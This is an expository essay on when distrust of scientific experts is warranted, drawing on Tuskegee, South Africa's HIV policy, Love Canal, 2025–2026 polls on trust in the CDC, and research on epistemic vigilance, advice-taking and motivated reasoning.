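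The researchers in the Tuskegee study understood syphilis but deceived their patients, so their competence gave the men no protection. Other doctors could have noticed, since the researchers published their results for decades. In 1965 Irwin Schatz, a physician in Detroit, wrote to object, and an official noted on the letter that she did not plan to answer it. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the Public Health Service, also complained. In 1969 a panel convened by the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), which by then ran the study, decided to continue it. The study ended only after Buxtun took the story to the press in 1972.

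The 1972 disclosure of the Tuskegee study may have shortened the lives of people who had never been in it. In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (2018), the economists Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker compared older Black men with other groups, before and after 1972, at different distances from Tuskegee. Older Black men who lived closer to Tuskegee saw doctors less often after the disclosure and died sooner. The estimates imply that life expectancy at age 45 for Black men fell by up to 1.5 years, though anything else that changed for older Black men near Tuskegee around 1972 would distort this figure.

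News of the Tuskegee study kept men in Alabama from their doctors in the 1970s, but it explains less about distrust in later decades. When Dwayne Brandon and colleagues surveyed adults in Baltimore for a 2005 paper, Black respondents trusted medical care less than white respondents did, but those who knew about the study trusted it no less than those who didn't. Black respondents' distrust could have come from worse treatment in their own lives.

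If Alsan and Wanamaker are right, well-founded distrust of one institution did harm when it spread to others. A man who refused to join another government study after 1972 was being sensible. But if he also stopped seeing a local doctor who treated his high blood pressure, he lost care that the scandal gave him much less reason to distrust.

### HIV drugs in South Africa

Thabo Mbeki, president of South Africa from 1999 to 2008, doubted that HIV caused AIDS and thought the drugs against it might be more dangerous than the disease. In 2000 he appointed an advisory panel that included Peter Duesberg and other scientists who shared those doubts. More than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed a declaration that the evidence for HIV as the cause was clear. The manufacturer of nevirapine, a drug that reduces transmission from mother to child, offered it free, but the government confined it to a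 few pilot sites until the country's Constitutional Court ordered wider access in 2002. General treatment in public hospitals began only in 2004.

Pride Chigwedere and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the delay had caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005, and 35,000 avoidable HIV infections in babies. They compared the number of people the government treated with the number they judged it could feasibly have treated. The estimated toll depends on that judgment, but it is large under any plausible assumption.

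Mbeki had understandable reasons to be suspicious. Under apartheid, a secret military program had looked for ways to reduce Black fertility. Drug companies were suing his government to block a law that would allow cheaper medicines. Early HIV drugs had serious side effects, and poverty makes people sicker. But scientists had already answered his objections. Controlled trials in several countries, some of them publicly funded, had shown that the drugs protected babies, and death rates had fallen wherever patients could get treatment.

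The Treatment Action Campaign, a South African movement led largely by people with HIV, distrusted the same drug companies. Its members had concluded that the companies were overcharging for drugs that worked, so they supported the government against the companies in a court case over prices. They also distrusted a scientific authority, their own health ministry, and were right to because it had broken with the expert community. They later sued the government to make it provide the HIV drug nevirapine.

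### What marked the warranted cases

Four features recur in the three cases of warranted distrust, but none was both present and usable by the doubters in all three.

| Case | Local knowledge the experts lacked | Unsuitable model | Institution's interest | Unanswered objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love Canal | Old stream beds and who was ill | Even spread from the dump | Cost of buying more homes | Officials dismissed the map |
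| Cumbria | How hill sheep graze and feed | Clay soil used to predict peat | Avoiding alarm about radiation | Scientists ignored warnings about the plots |
| Tuskegee | None that would have helped | None | Research that needed untreated men | An official left a doctor's letter unanswered |
| South Africa | Effects of poverty on health | None shown | Drug companies' profits | Trials had answered the main ones |

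An institutional interest appears in every row, including the one where distrust was disastrous, so it cannot by itself be strong evidence that an assurance is false. Nearly every institution that issues an assurance would be harmed by bad news. If nine in ten false assurances and eight in ten true ones come from officials with such an interest, noticing the interest multiplies the odds that an assurance is false by only 9/8.

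Local knowledge deserves more weight when it bears on the experts' reasoning. The stream beds mattered because they contradicted the experts' assumption of even spread. Mbeki's point about poverty was true, but it was compatible with HIV causing AIDS and with the drugs working.

The best way to tell the cases apart is by how experts respond to a specific objection. The health department could have split its data by wet and dry homes in the fall of 1978, and it found something when it finally did. Mbeki's critics had already run the relevant trials. This test can also be abused, because a doubter can always invent another objection and complain that nobody has answered it. The test counts only if the objection is specific enough that an answer could defeat it.

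Most of these signs were visible at Love Canal at the time. The residents had the map, had heard the officials' dismissals, and knew that the state was openly buying houses. They could also see that Paigen had little to gain by siding with them, because her institute belonged to the state health department and she was contradicting her own employer. Farmers in Cumbria learned that the model was bad only when they saw its forecasts fail. At Tuskegee, physicians who read the journals could see the signs, but the patients saw only free medical care. A layperson who looks for these signs will catch some bad assurances and miss others, especially when the experts are lying.

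### Can low status justify distrust?

The Love Canal residents were working-class families facing professional scientists, and the remark about housewives suggests that this affected how officials heard them. In *Status Distrust of Scientific Experts* (2022), the philosopher Hugh Desmond argues that such differences in status can make distrust reasonable even when it is stubborn, meaning it survives further evidence and proof of the experts' competence. People of low status are exposed to the decisions of people of high status. Desmond thinks they may justifiably refuse to defer, even to experts they know are competent, unless they can be confident that the experts care about their interests.

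In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service deceived Black men with syphilis and withheld treatment from them. A Black sharecropper in 1950 would have been right to distrust the Service even if every doctor in it had been brilliant, because their brilliance was no evidence that they would act in his interest.

*When is it Rational to Distrust Scientists?* (2026) replies that the stubborn distrust Desmond describes is irrational, and uses Love Canal as an example of rational resistance. It argues that the residents' distrust was warranted and came either from the scientists' own irrationality or from a difference in values. Paigen noticed such a difference herself. Both sides called their approach conservative, but the department meant caution about declaring the area unsafe, while she meant caution about declaring it safe. The choice between them depends on inductive risk, the harm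 that would follow from each kind of error.

The reply is right about refusing evidence as such. Low status may give someone a reason to find an expert's "safe" less informative, as the shareholder's "yes" was. But it cannot make everything the expert says uninformative, and it gives no reason to discount independent experts who reach the same answer. If a person would stay equally suspicious whatever the experts found, the suspicion is not a response to the findings. Desmond's best insight, that evidence of goodwill has to be about goodwill, still holds. Officials who answer a charge of not caring by listing their qualifications have not addressed the charge.

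Love Canal is a less tidy example than the reply suggests, though. According to the governor's panel, by 1980 many residents would believe only bad news about themselves, which the panel blamed on the bungled chromosome study. In 2008 Gibbs called the state's follow-up study a "final whitewash" (Scott, 2008, *Former Residents Gather for 30th Anniversary of Love Canal Emergency Declaration*). She complained specifically that it left many people out, and its researchers admitted that it did. But its preliminary findings included higher rates of birth defects and of bladder and kidney cancer, which a whitewash would probably have omitted. The same people's distrust can be warranted at first and closer to stubbornness thirty years later.

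### Trust in the CDC in 2025 and 2026

People are now having a similar argument about the CDC. In a poll of about 2,200 American adults in March and April 2026, 50% trusted the agency's health recommendations, down from 77% in 2025 (Mogensen, 2026, *Americans’ trust in the CDC has plummeted since 2025, new poll finds*). Nearly all of the decline was among Democrats and independents.

| Trust the CDC's recommendations | 2025 | 2026 |
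|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 92% | 34% |
| Independents | 77% | 47% |
| Republicans | 63% | 67% |

Between the two polls, the Trump administration overhauled the CDC. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed scientists who had advised the agency on vaccines. Rozansky records that in August 2025 the administration fired the CDC's director, and the agency's chief medical officer resigned. The agency also stopped coordinating closely with the World Health Organization and tried to cut the number of vaccines it recommends for children, a change that opponents challenged in court.

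Party loyalty must explain part of the shift, since 86% of Democrats disapproved of the changes at the health agencies and 80% of Republicans approved. It explains the 30-point fall in trust among independents less well. Although most Republicans approved of the changes, their trust rose only four points, which is within the margin of error for a poll this size. Trust in doctors, nurses and bodies such as the American Cancer Society stayed at 80% or more, so most people who distrust the CDC still trust other medical authorities.

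Two of the marks are present. The agency's leadership had a position on vaccines before it reviewed the evidence, and many specialists have objected publicly. The dismissals are a further sign, absent at Love Canal, because an agency that removes its specialists loses some of the knowledge that made it worth trusting. Members of either party therefore have good reason to place less trust in its new vaccine advice, but not in everything it publishes, since a change of leadership does not make every count of flu cases wrong. Republicans who distrusted the agency before 2025 may have had good reasons, but the later upheaval cannot be among them.

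Parents have already had to choose between advice from the government and advice from medical societies. In August 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional society of US children's doctors, recommended COVID-19 vaccination for all children aged 6 to 23 months. The CDC had stopped recommending it for healthy children. In such a conflict a layperson should usually side with the societies, because their members have relevant training. But agreement among several societies is weaker evidence than it looks when they rely on the same few studies. Societies also have financial interests, since their members are paid to give vaccinations and some accept money from manufacturers.

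Health agencies in other countries are a useful check, because they answer to different politicians. A parent should compare what they say about safety and effectiveness before comparing their vaccine schedules. Two countries can agree that a vaccine works and still recommend it to different groups, because the disease is rarer in one country or its health service has less money.

It also helps to ask what changed before the advice did. If the CDC cites a new trial, a parent can check whether medical societies dispute the trial or accept it and weigh the risks differently. If only the CDC's leadership changed, the new advice is little evidence about vaccines. But if a CDC run by critics of vaccines still recommends one, that is stronger evidence that the vaccine is worth having than the same recommendation would have been in 2020.

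## Are people too trusting or too suspicious of what experts tell them?

A parent who compares the CDC's vaccine advice with a foreign agency's is deliberately checking a source. Some psychologists think people make similar checks whenever they are told something, quickly and mostly without noticing. Others think people believe what they hear unless something makes them doubt it. The first view predicts that people will wrongly reject good expert advice, while the second predicts that they will believe bad advice.

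### Why listeners have to check

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that listeners want true, relevant information, while speakers want to influence listeners, which a falsehood sometimes does better than the truth. Honest error is a smaller problem, because other people are wrong no more often than the listener is, and they know things the listener doesn't. But if listeners had no defense against deception, they might lose so much by listening that they stopped, and then speakers would gain nothing by talking. Since people talk all the time, Sperber and colleagues infer that humans evolved ways of limiting deception along with the ability to communicate.

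Suppose a listener gains 1 point for believing a true message and loses 4 for believing a false one. If 70% of messages are true, someone who believes them all loses half a point per message on average. Someone who checks them, accepting 90% of the true messages and 30% of the false ones, gains about a quarter of a point. But if more than about 97% of messages are true, believing them all works better, because the checker loses more points by rejecting true messages than they save by rejecting false ones.

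Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. People walk without fear of collisions, but only because everyone pays a little attention to where the others are going.

### Checking the source and the claim

A good informant has to be competent and also willing to share what they know. Both can vary with the subject and the situation. For example, Joan may be a reliable guide to Japanese prints except when she is selling one. Judging people this precisely takes effort, so listeners often rely on a general impression. In one experiment, people rated how trustworthy faces looked after seeing them for a tenth of a second, and these ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. This suggests that people form such impressions quickly, but it doesn't show whether the impressions are accurate.

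Listeners also check the claim itself. They have to recall some related beliefs to understand a sentence, and Sperber and colleagues argue that checking the claim against those beliefs takes little extra effort. A listener will dismiss a drunk in the street who reports a white elephant around the corner, but will revise their guess about a man's age if he looks 22 and says he is 29. The choice is harder when a trusted source contradicts a confident belief, as when a doctor tells a patient who feels well that their blood pressure is dangerous. The patient has to give up either the belief or some trust in the doctor.

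When an expert contradicts what someone believes, Sperber and colleagues expect the person to make the smallest change that removes the conflict. Most patients have few firm beliefs about blood pressure, so they should usually accept what a doctor tells them about it. A patient with a dozen connected beliefs about the dangers of vaccines would have to revise many of them to accept a doctor's advice on vaccination, and may find it easier to stop trusting the doctor.

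A speaker can use an argument to persuade listeners who wouldn't take her word for a claim. In an example from *Epistemic Vigilance*, Andy doubts that his friend Steve has a girlfriend, but Barbara thinks he does. Instead of just saying so, she mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy can accept that and draw the same conclusion himself, without relying on her opinion of Steve's love life.

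Sperber and colleagues think reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments with others, which would explain why people find arguments for their own side much more easily than arguments against it. When two sides disagree but both want the right answer, this bias divides the work efficiently, since each side makes its own case and checks the other's. When everyone in a group agrees, nobody checks the arguments, and the members' views tend to become more extreme.

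Argument helps experts less than it helps Barbara. If she were a climate scientist, her evidence would be ice cores and the physics of radiation, and Andy would have to take her word for those too.

### What young children can do

If vigilance is a basic human ability, it should appear early. At 16 months, children notice when someone uses a familiar word for the wrong thing, and by the age of two they often try to correct statements they think are false. In a 2004 study by Fabrice Clément and colleagues, children met one puppet that always gave the right answer and another that gave strange ones. Four- and five-year-olds tended to believe the reliable puppet, but they trusted what they had seen for themselves over what either puppet said.

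Children take longer to understand deception. Olivier Mascaro and Dan Sperber told children that a puppet was a "big liar". Three-year-olds tended to believe the puppet anyway, while older children inferred that the opposite of what it said was true.

The philosopher Kourken Michaelian, in *The Evolution of Testimony*, objects that these children already knew which puppet to distrust because the experimenters had told or shown them, so the studies don't show whether children can spot a liar without help. He is right, but a layperson judging an expert is often in the children's position. They may already know who employs the expert, or that the expert's last forecast failed, but they still have to use that knowledge.

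### Do people believe by default?

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people first accept every statement and only then, if at all, reject it. In his best-known experiment, participants read sentences about supposed words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then saw a signal that the sentence was true or false. When a distraction interrupted them as the signal appeared, they tended to remember false sentences as true, which is what we would expect if belief comes first and rejection takes extra work.

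Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody has a reason to care whether a Monishna is a star. When Uri Hasson and colleagues repeated the experiment with statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. Gilbert's view also overlooks that people who become critical only when circumstances call for it must already be watching for those circumstances.

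Research on lying gives stronger support to the idea that people believe what they are told by default. People can tell lies from truths only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. They look for the wrong signs. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64% of people thought that liars look away. But of 46 studies that tested this, 35 found no difference, 5 found that liars look away more and 6 found that they look away less. Training and police experience don't improve accuracy much.

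The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains the 54% with an analogy to a true-or-false exam. If 10 of 100 questions were easy enough for everyone to get right and the other 90 so hard that everyone had to guess, students would average 55. Similarly, a few liars may be obvious to everyone and the rest undetectable. Levine also finds that people judge most messages to be honest whether they are or not. This habit makes people more accurate where most messages are honest than in a laboratory where half are lies. For example, someone who believes 70% of truths and 62% of lies is right 54% of the time in the laboratory, but about 67% of the time where nine messages in ten are honest.

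Michaelian concludes that speakers' honesty, rather than listeners' vigilance, makes communication reliable. Lying is hard because a liar has to suppress the truth, keep a story consistent and watch how the listener reacts. It also makes most people feel bad and can damage their reputation. Most speakers therefore tell the truth, so listeners can believe them by default and become suspicious only when someone behaves oddly.

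Sperber answered in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013) that speakers are honest largely because listeners would catch them lying. A low rate of lying doesn't show that vigilance is unnecessary, just as a low rate of fare-dodging doesn't show that a railroad could do without ticket inspectors. Michaelian has a good reply, which is that listeners are poor inspectors because they do barely better than chance at telling lies from truths. He accepts that people often discover lies later, from physical evidence or from someone else, and that the prospect of this deters liars. But he doesn't count later discovery as vigilance, so part of the dispute is about what the word means.

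In science, the later discovery of dishonesty matters most. No layperson will catch a dishonest researcher by tone of voice, but a colleague who repeats the experiment might. Sperber and colleagues treat peer review, conference debate and professional qualifications as vigilance that institutions carry out on everyone's behalf. Believing scientists by default is reasonable to the extent that these checks work soon enough, and the Tuskegee study went on for forty years before it was exposed.

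### How much weight people give to advice

Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote *Epistemic Vigilance*, argues in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday* that people are far from gullible. He thinks they resist new ideas by default and reject good information more often than they accept bad information.

His best evidence comes from experiments on advice. A participant estimates something, such as the distance between two cities, then sees another person's estimate and may revise their own. Researchers calculate:

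weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people to measure how far people move their estimates toward advice they receive. When participants knew nothing special about the adviser, they moved 37% of the way on average, like someone who first guesses 400 miles, hears 600 and settles on 474. The average was 32% when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice and 48% when it suggested good advice.

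If two people are equally accurate and make independent errors, each should give the other's estimate a weight of 50%. Giving an adviser less weight than that adds little error when the adviser is a peer, but a lot when the adviser is much more accurate. The table compares a peer with an expert whose typical error is a third of the listener's. It sets the average squared error of the listener's first guess at 100 and assumes that neither person tends to guess too high or too low.

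| | Peer | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight to give the advice | 50% | 90% |
| Weight people give on average | 37% | 48% |
| Error at the best weight | 50 | 10 |
| Error at the average weight | 53 | 30 |

People who treat a real expert the way participants in these experiments treated good advisers would therefore improve a lot on their own guess, but their error would still be three times as large as it needed to be.

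People may give advice too little weight even when they know how good it is. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, with advice from seven artificial advisers that differed in accuracy and confidence. Participants adjusted to the different advisers, but they gave their own judgment too much weight even when the researchers told them how accurate both they and the adviser were. This made their final answers much less accurate than they could have been, and they used advice least well when it came from the better advisers.

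The bias seems to be specific to other people's opinions. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* contrasts advice-taking with experiments in which people revise a probability after seeing new evidence. In those experiments, people sometimes give their initial estimate too much weight and sometimes too little, with no consistent bias in either direction.

These experiments support Mercier more on ordinary estimates, where people have just committed themselves to a guess, than on science. The vaccine skeptics whom Pfänder and his colleagues studied had also given their own answers first, yet they accepted most of the scientific answers. And the advisers in the experiments weren't trying to fool anyone. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees with Mercier that people are discerning, but not that this makes deception rare and unsuccessful. Sperber and colleagues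 concede that vigilance doesn't stop "mistaken ideas, undeserved reputations and empty creeds" from spreading through whole populations.

Excessive distrust may be harder to correct than excessive trust. Harkness (2020), in a review of Mercier's book, cites experiments by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi in which the most trusting people were the best at working out whom to trust. This may be because trusting people get more practice. They often find out when they have believed a bad adviser, while someone who ignores a good adviser may never learn what they missed.

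### Why science is a hard case for vigilance

Mercier thinks that people's instincts about trust evolved for dealing with others face to face, and that they work poorly for science because its claims are counterintuitive and come from strangers. Checking a claim against existing beliefs works well for gossip, but it leads people to doubt many of the best findings in science. Continents don't seem to move, and injecting a healthy baby to prevent a disease the parents have never seen doesn't seem cautious. An expert who reports such findings therefore faces initial doubt that a neighbor recommending a folk remedy does not.

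People also have trouble judging whether an expert source means well. They can often tell that a friend does, because they have seen the friend pass up chances to take advantage of them. But a health agency has thousands of employees they will never meet. Those employees may want the same things they do, since they vaccinate their own children, but official announcements don't show this, and the agency's budget and the politicians it answers to are much easier to see.

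Distance from experts can also make people too trusting. Sperber and colleagues think people notice when two acquaintances are repeating the same rumor, but seldom notice when this happens across a whole society. Reputations can then grow because people pass them on without checking them. If a revered figure says something baffling, followers may decide it must be deep and leave the authorities to interpret it. An outsider who accepts a sentence about quantum mechanics without understanding it does much the same thing, except that physicists check one another.

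If distrust of science often comes from checking the source, people should be able to distrust scientists without believing in a conspiracy. *Beyond deficit and coexistence* (Süerdem, Zdravkov and Ivanov, 2026) found this pattern in a 2021 survey of 35,075 people in 38 European countries. Respondents who described scientists with words such as "arrogant", "narrow-minded" or "immoral" were more mistrustful of science, by 0.300 on the model's scale. Belief in conspiracies accounted for only 0.019 of that, about 6%. The belief that science mostly benefits the well-off had a slightly larger association with mistrust (0.381), and conspiracy beliefs accounted for an even smaller share of it.

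The survey can't show what causes what. Part of the link also comes from overlap in what was measured, because the measure of mistrust included doubts about whether scientists are trustworthy, and calling scientists immoral is nearly the same as calling them untrustworthy. But conspiracy beliefs played only a small role, and refuting them would do little for people whose complaint is that scientists look down on them.

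### Groups that teach distrust in advance

Someone who understands how people check their sources can use those checks to turn people against reliable sources. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a group an echo chamber when its members have learned to distrust everyone outside it. Hearing the other side can change the minds of people who had never heard it, but members of an echo chamber have already heard it and have an explanation ready for why it is lying.

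Suppose the leader of a health movement warns followers that doctors will call its remedy useless because drug companies pay them to. Before the warning, a doctor's verdict of "useless" might have had a likelihood ratio of 9. Followers who believe the warning expect doctors to say this whether or not the remedy works, so for them the ratio is 1 and the verdict doesn't change how much they believe in the remedy.

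The leader also gains trust, because every new critic seems to confirm the leader's warning that doctors would object. Suppose a follower thinks there is a 50% chance that the leader is a good guide, and that a good guide would be twice as likely as a bad one to predict the doctors' objections. When the doctors object, the follower's confidence that the leader is a good guide rises to 67%.

The followers are reasoning quite well given what they believe, but they wrongly credit the leader for an easy prediction. Anyone selling a useless remedy can foresee that doctors will object. The leader would deserve some credit for correctly predicting something that doctors would have got wrong, such as a recovery they had ruled out.

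Warning people about a source in advance can be reasonable. A teacher who tells students to be wary of tobacco-funded research is also leading them to treat its findings as weaker evidence before they read it. But the teacher names a financial interest and warns only about people who have it, so students can still learn from everyone else. The movement's leader calls any doctor who disagrees corrupt, including one who has never taken a company's money.

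### When wanting not to be deceived helps

Gierth and Bromme (2018), in *When motivated reasoning is reasonable*, point out that one common motive, the wish not to be fooled, could improve reasoning, though people usually talk about motives as spoiling it. A layperson may be unable to test an expert's claims about the health effects of sugar, but learning that Coca-Cola funds the expert gives them a reason to look harder at anything the expert says in sugar's favor.

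*Beware of vested interests* (Gierth and Bromme, 2020) tested this idea with a kind of table that most people misread. Suppose 98 patients recover on drug A and 49 don't, while 63 recover on drug B and 21 don't. Drug B has the higher recovery rate, 75% compared with 67%, but many people choose A because 98 is the biggest number. In the experiment, a similar table compared the memory of people who had drunk chocolate milk with that of people who had drunk plain milk. A man described as a scientist, a health insurer's spokesman or a chocolate milk lobbyist then drew a conclusion from it that was always wrong.

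When the lobbyist praised his own product, about 54% of participants read the table correctly, compared with about 33% when he argued against it (odds ratio 2.31). The side taken by the scientist or the insurer made no detectable difference. The lobbyist's effect appeared mainly among people who were good with numbers, so suspicion seems to have made them do a calculation they were already able to do.

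The evidence is thin because Gierth and Bromme analyzed only the 293 of 507 participants who remembered who the speaker was, and only 107 of those had seen the lobbyist. Readers can't be vigilant about an expert's employer if they ignore it, and more than 40% of the participants had missed or forgotten it within minutes.

Because the lobbyist was always wrong, suspicion could only help. A participant who assumed he was lying and picked the other answer would have scored as a careful reader. That can't be the whole explanation, because people who were bad with numbers should then have improved too, and they didn't. But the experiment doesn't show what suspicion does when the lobbyist is telling the truth. In that case, careful readers should find that the table supports him, while readers who only want to prove him wrong may misread it.

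The wish not to be deceived is useful because it makes people look closely at claims that serve the speaker. But listeners' own interests can lead them to look closely at other claims instead, such as those they would hate to be true. Gierth and Bromme asked participants how they felt about banning chocolate milk from school cafeterias, but did not analyze whether those feelings affected how participants read the table.

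## Do people doubt experts more when a finding is costly to them?

The US Surgeon General's 1964 report on the dangers of smoking persuaded smokers less than nonsmokers. Smokers' doubt may have been self-serving, since they had more to lose if the report was right, or they may have already thought cigarettes were safer. Comparing the two groups can't show which explanation is correct. Psychologists have since run experiments that keep the evidence much the same but vary how much the reader would lose if it were true. The reader might face an illness, the loss of a favorite habit, a law they dislike, a financial loss or an insult to their group. Some of these experiments found strong effects, but one of the largest found none.

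### Reasoning toward a wanted conclusion

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), which set out the theory behind most of this research, argues that people's goals affect which memories and rules of reasoning come to mind. People who only want to be right use whatever method they think best, while those who want a particular answer look for facts and rules that lead to it, usually without noticing that they are ignoring others. For example, students who hope to do well at university may recall past successes more readily than failures, then work out a theory about why people with a personality like theirs succeed.

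Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995), in *A New Look at Motivated Inference*, tested whether people hold such flattering theories because they want to believe them. In three studies, participants favored theories of success that suited them only when the researchers had threatened their self-esteem.

Kunda's main point is that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would convince a neutral observer, and give it up if they can't. In one study she describes, sports fans whose team had lost because of a fluke still thought it would win a rematch, while fans whose team had lost without one no longer had faith in it.

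Someone who dislikes what an expert says may point out, as an excuse, that a company paid for the research, that the sample was small or that the expert has been wrong before. Goldman and Anderson advise laypeople to look for such things. A self-serving doubter can therefore follow their advice exactly, and go wrong only by applying it only to some experts.

The theory also suggests that self-serving doubt should be most common when a finding rests on a single new study. Such a study nearly always has some weakness that a reader can seize on, but it is much harder to find a weakness that would explain away dozens of trials by different teams.

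### Two standards of evidence

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich says that people ask "Can I believe this?" when they welcome a claim, and are satisfied with some supporting evidence. When a claim is unwelcome, they ask "Must I believe this?", and any serious flaw lets them answer no. Either standard can be reasonable. American courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict someone of a crime, but to make the same person pay damages they require only that the claim is more likely true than not. But courts set the standard before hearing the evidence, while a motivated reasoner chooses it based on whether they like the conclusion.

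Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper found this double standard in a 1979 experiment that Kunda reviews. They gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with different methods, one concluding that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't, along with criticisms of both. Participants on each side complained about small samples or missing controls in the study they disliked, and became more extreme in their original views. Yet after reading one study, before they saw any criticisms, both sides had moved toward its conclusion. They resisted unwelcome evidence once they had criticisms to use against it, as Kunda's theory predicts.

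The stricter question can also improve people's reasoning. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, gave 44 Cornell students a questionnaire that classed each as having either strong, changeable emotions or mild, steady ones. The students then heard a hypothesis that everyone with one of these temperaments dies early. They saw four cards, each standing for a person. Two cards showed a temperament, one of each kind, with the person's age at death, early or late, on the back. The other two showed whether the person had died early or late, with the temperament on the back. Students had to choose the two cards that would test the hypothesis.

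Testing the hypothesis that everyone with steady emotions dies early requires checking the steady person and the person who died late, because only a steady person who died late could disprove it. People usually overlook the person who died late. Among students whose own temperament was the supposedly deadly one, 46% chose correctly, compared with 10% of the other students.

In a second experiment, 80 students tested stereotypes about ethnic groups or the sexes. Of those who tested a negative stereotype about their own group, 52% chose correctly, compared with 16% of the rest. The students' familiarity with their own group doesn't explain the difference, because only 14% of those who tested a flattering stereotype about their own group chose correctly.

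Both samples were small, but the pattern was the same in each, and it resembles the effect of the chocolate milk lobbyist. An unwelcome claim led people to look for the case that would refute it. The harm comes from not looking equally hard at welcome claims. Suppose 100 ill people and 100 healthy people take a medical test that is wrong 10% of the time. They might all accept the first result, or they might accept good news at once but repeat the test after bad news and believe the second result. If errors on the two tests are independent, the outcomes are:

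| | Everyone accepts the first result | People repeat the test after bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people who conclude they are healthy | 10 | 19 |
| Healthy people who conclude they are ill | 10 | 1 |
| Total mistakes | 20 | 20 |

Nobody has misread a result, and the total number of mistakes is the same, but nearly all of them are now in the direction people wanted. In the table, 81 of the 82 people who conclude that they are ill after two tests are right, compared with 99 of the 118 who conclude that they are healthy. This suggests that a smoker who has looked hard for flaws in the research on lung cancer and ended up convinced by it is more credible than one who has looked just as hard and ended up reassured.

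### Threats to health and habits

Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes a 1992 experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez. Participants thought they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. They put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it turned green. The researchers told some that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed color. People hoping for green waited much longer before they accepted the result.

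Ditto and Lopez found that people also want more evidence when the unwelcome conclusion is about someone else. Participants judged a student's intelligence from a stack of cards, nearly all of them unflattering, and could stop when they had made up their minds. Those who liked the student kept turning over cards in search of something good, while those who disliked him soon stopped.

In two experiments by Ditto and colleagues, people who had apparently tested positive for a fictitious deficiency rated the condition as less serious and the test as less accurate than those who had apparently tested negative. In 2003, Ditto and other colleagues reported new versions designed to separate how unwelcome a diagnosis is from how unexpected it is. People again doubted unwelcome diagnoses more.

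Waiting longer for good news can be reasonable, and anyone facing a serious diagnosis has good reason to repeat the test. It is harder to defend people's rating a disease as less serious when they have it, because having a disease does not make it milder.

In an experiment Kunda published in 1987, the only people who showed extra doubt about a health claim were those for whom it implied serious harm. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Heavy and light consumers did not differ in this way among men, who presumably had similar beliefs about coffee but were not at risk according to the article. The difference among women also disappeared when the article described the health risks as minor.

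In a 1989 study by Kunda and B. R. Sherman, some participants read that caffeine makes a serious disease worse, and others read that it slows the disease down. Heavy caffeine consumers doubted the research when it showed caffeine to be harmful, and light consumers doubted it when it showed caffeine to be beneficial. The doubters also listed fewer strengths in the methods of the research they had read about and rated those methods as less sound, including the sample size and the prestige of the research institution, which don't depend on the findings.

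The doubters could still tell good methods from bad. Like everyone else, they rated the study's strong features above its weak ones, but they gave the strong ones lower marks than other readers did. This is a milder fault than refusing to look at the evidence. If a dozen good studies reached the same conclusion about caffeine, a reader who discounted each one slightly would still end up believing them.

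### Policies people dislike

People can also dislike a scientific finding because of what governments might do about it. Campbell and Kay tested this idea in four studies in *Solution Aversion* (2014). Campbell said in Duke University's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014) that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement about global warming from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Some also read about a solution based on government regulation, and others about one in which the United States would profit from green technology. Among Republicans, 17% agreed with the IPCC when the solution was regulation and 64% when it was green technology, according to Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers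 don't accept climate science* (2014). About 80% of Democrats agreed in both cases.

Liberals reacted similarly to a different issue. In the fourth study, on crime, supporters of gun control became more skeptical of a problem when they disliked the proposed solution.

This evidence is weaker than the 47-point gap suggests. Participants had just read the science and a policy together, so some Republicans who said they disagreed with the IPCC may have been objecting to the regulation, as Jamieson would expect. Campbell and Kay also called for studies with larger samples and more specific methods in *Denying problems when we don't like the political solutions* (2014).

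Ordinary surveys can't settle this question. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike, people who believed more strongly in climate change were more likely to support a policy to address it. But as they point out, people may oppose the policy because they doubt the science, or the reverse.

It is also unclear what the regulation threatened. A carbon rule may cost a Republican money, but a subsidy for green technology may too. Campbell told VICE News that the effect is "about ideology not about party membership". On that view, Republicans resisted the science because regulation conflicted with their own principles, and would have even if nobody they knew had cared.

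### Who counts as an expert

Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman give more weight to group membership. Kahan argues that one person's opinion about the climate has no effect on the climate, but that a person can lose the respect of friends and colleagues by holding an opinion they reject. People therefore have a reason to believe what their group believes, whether or not it is true.

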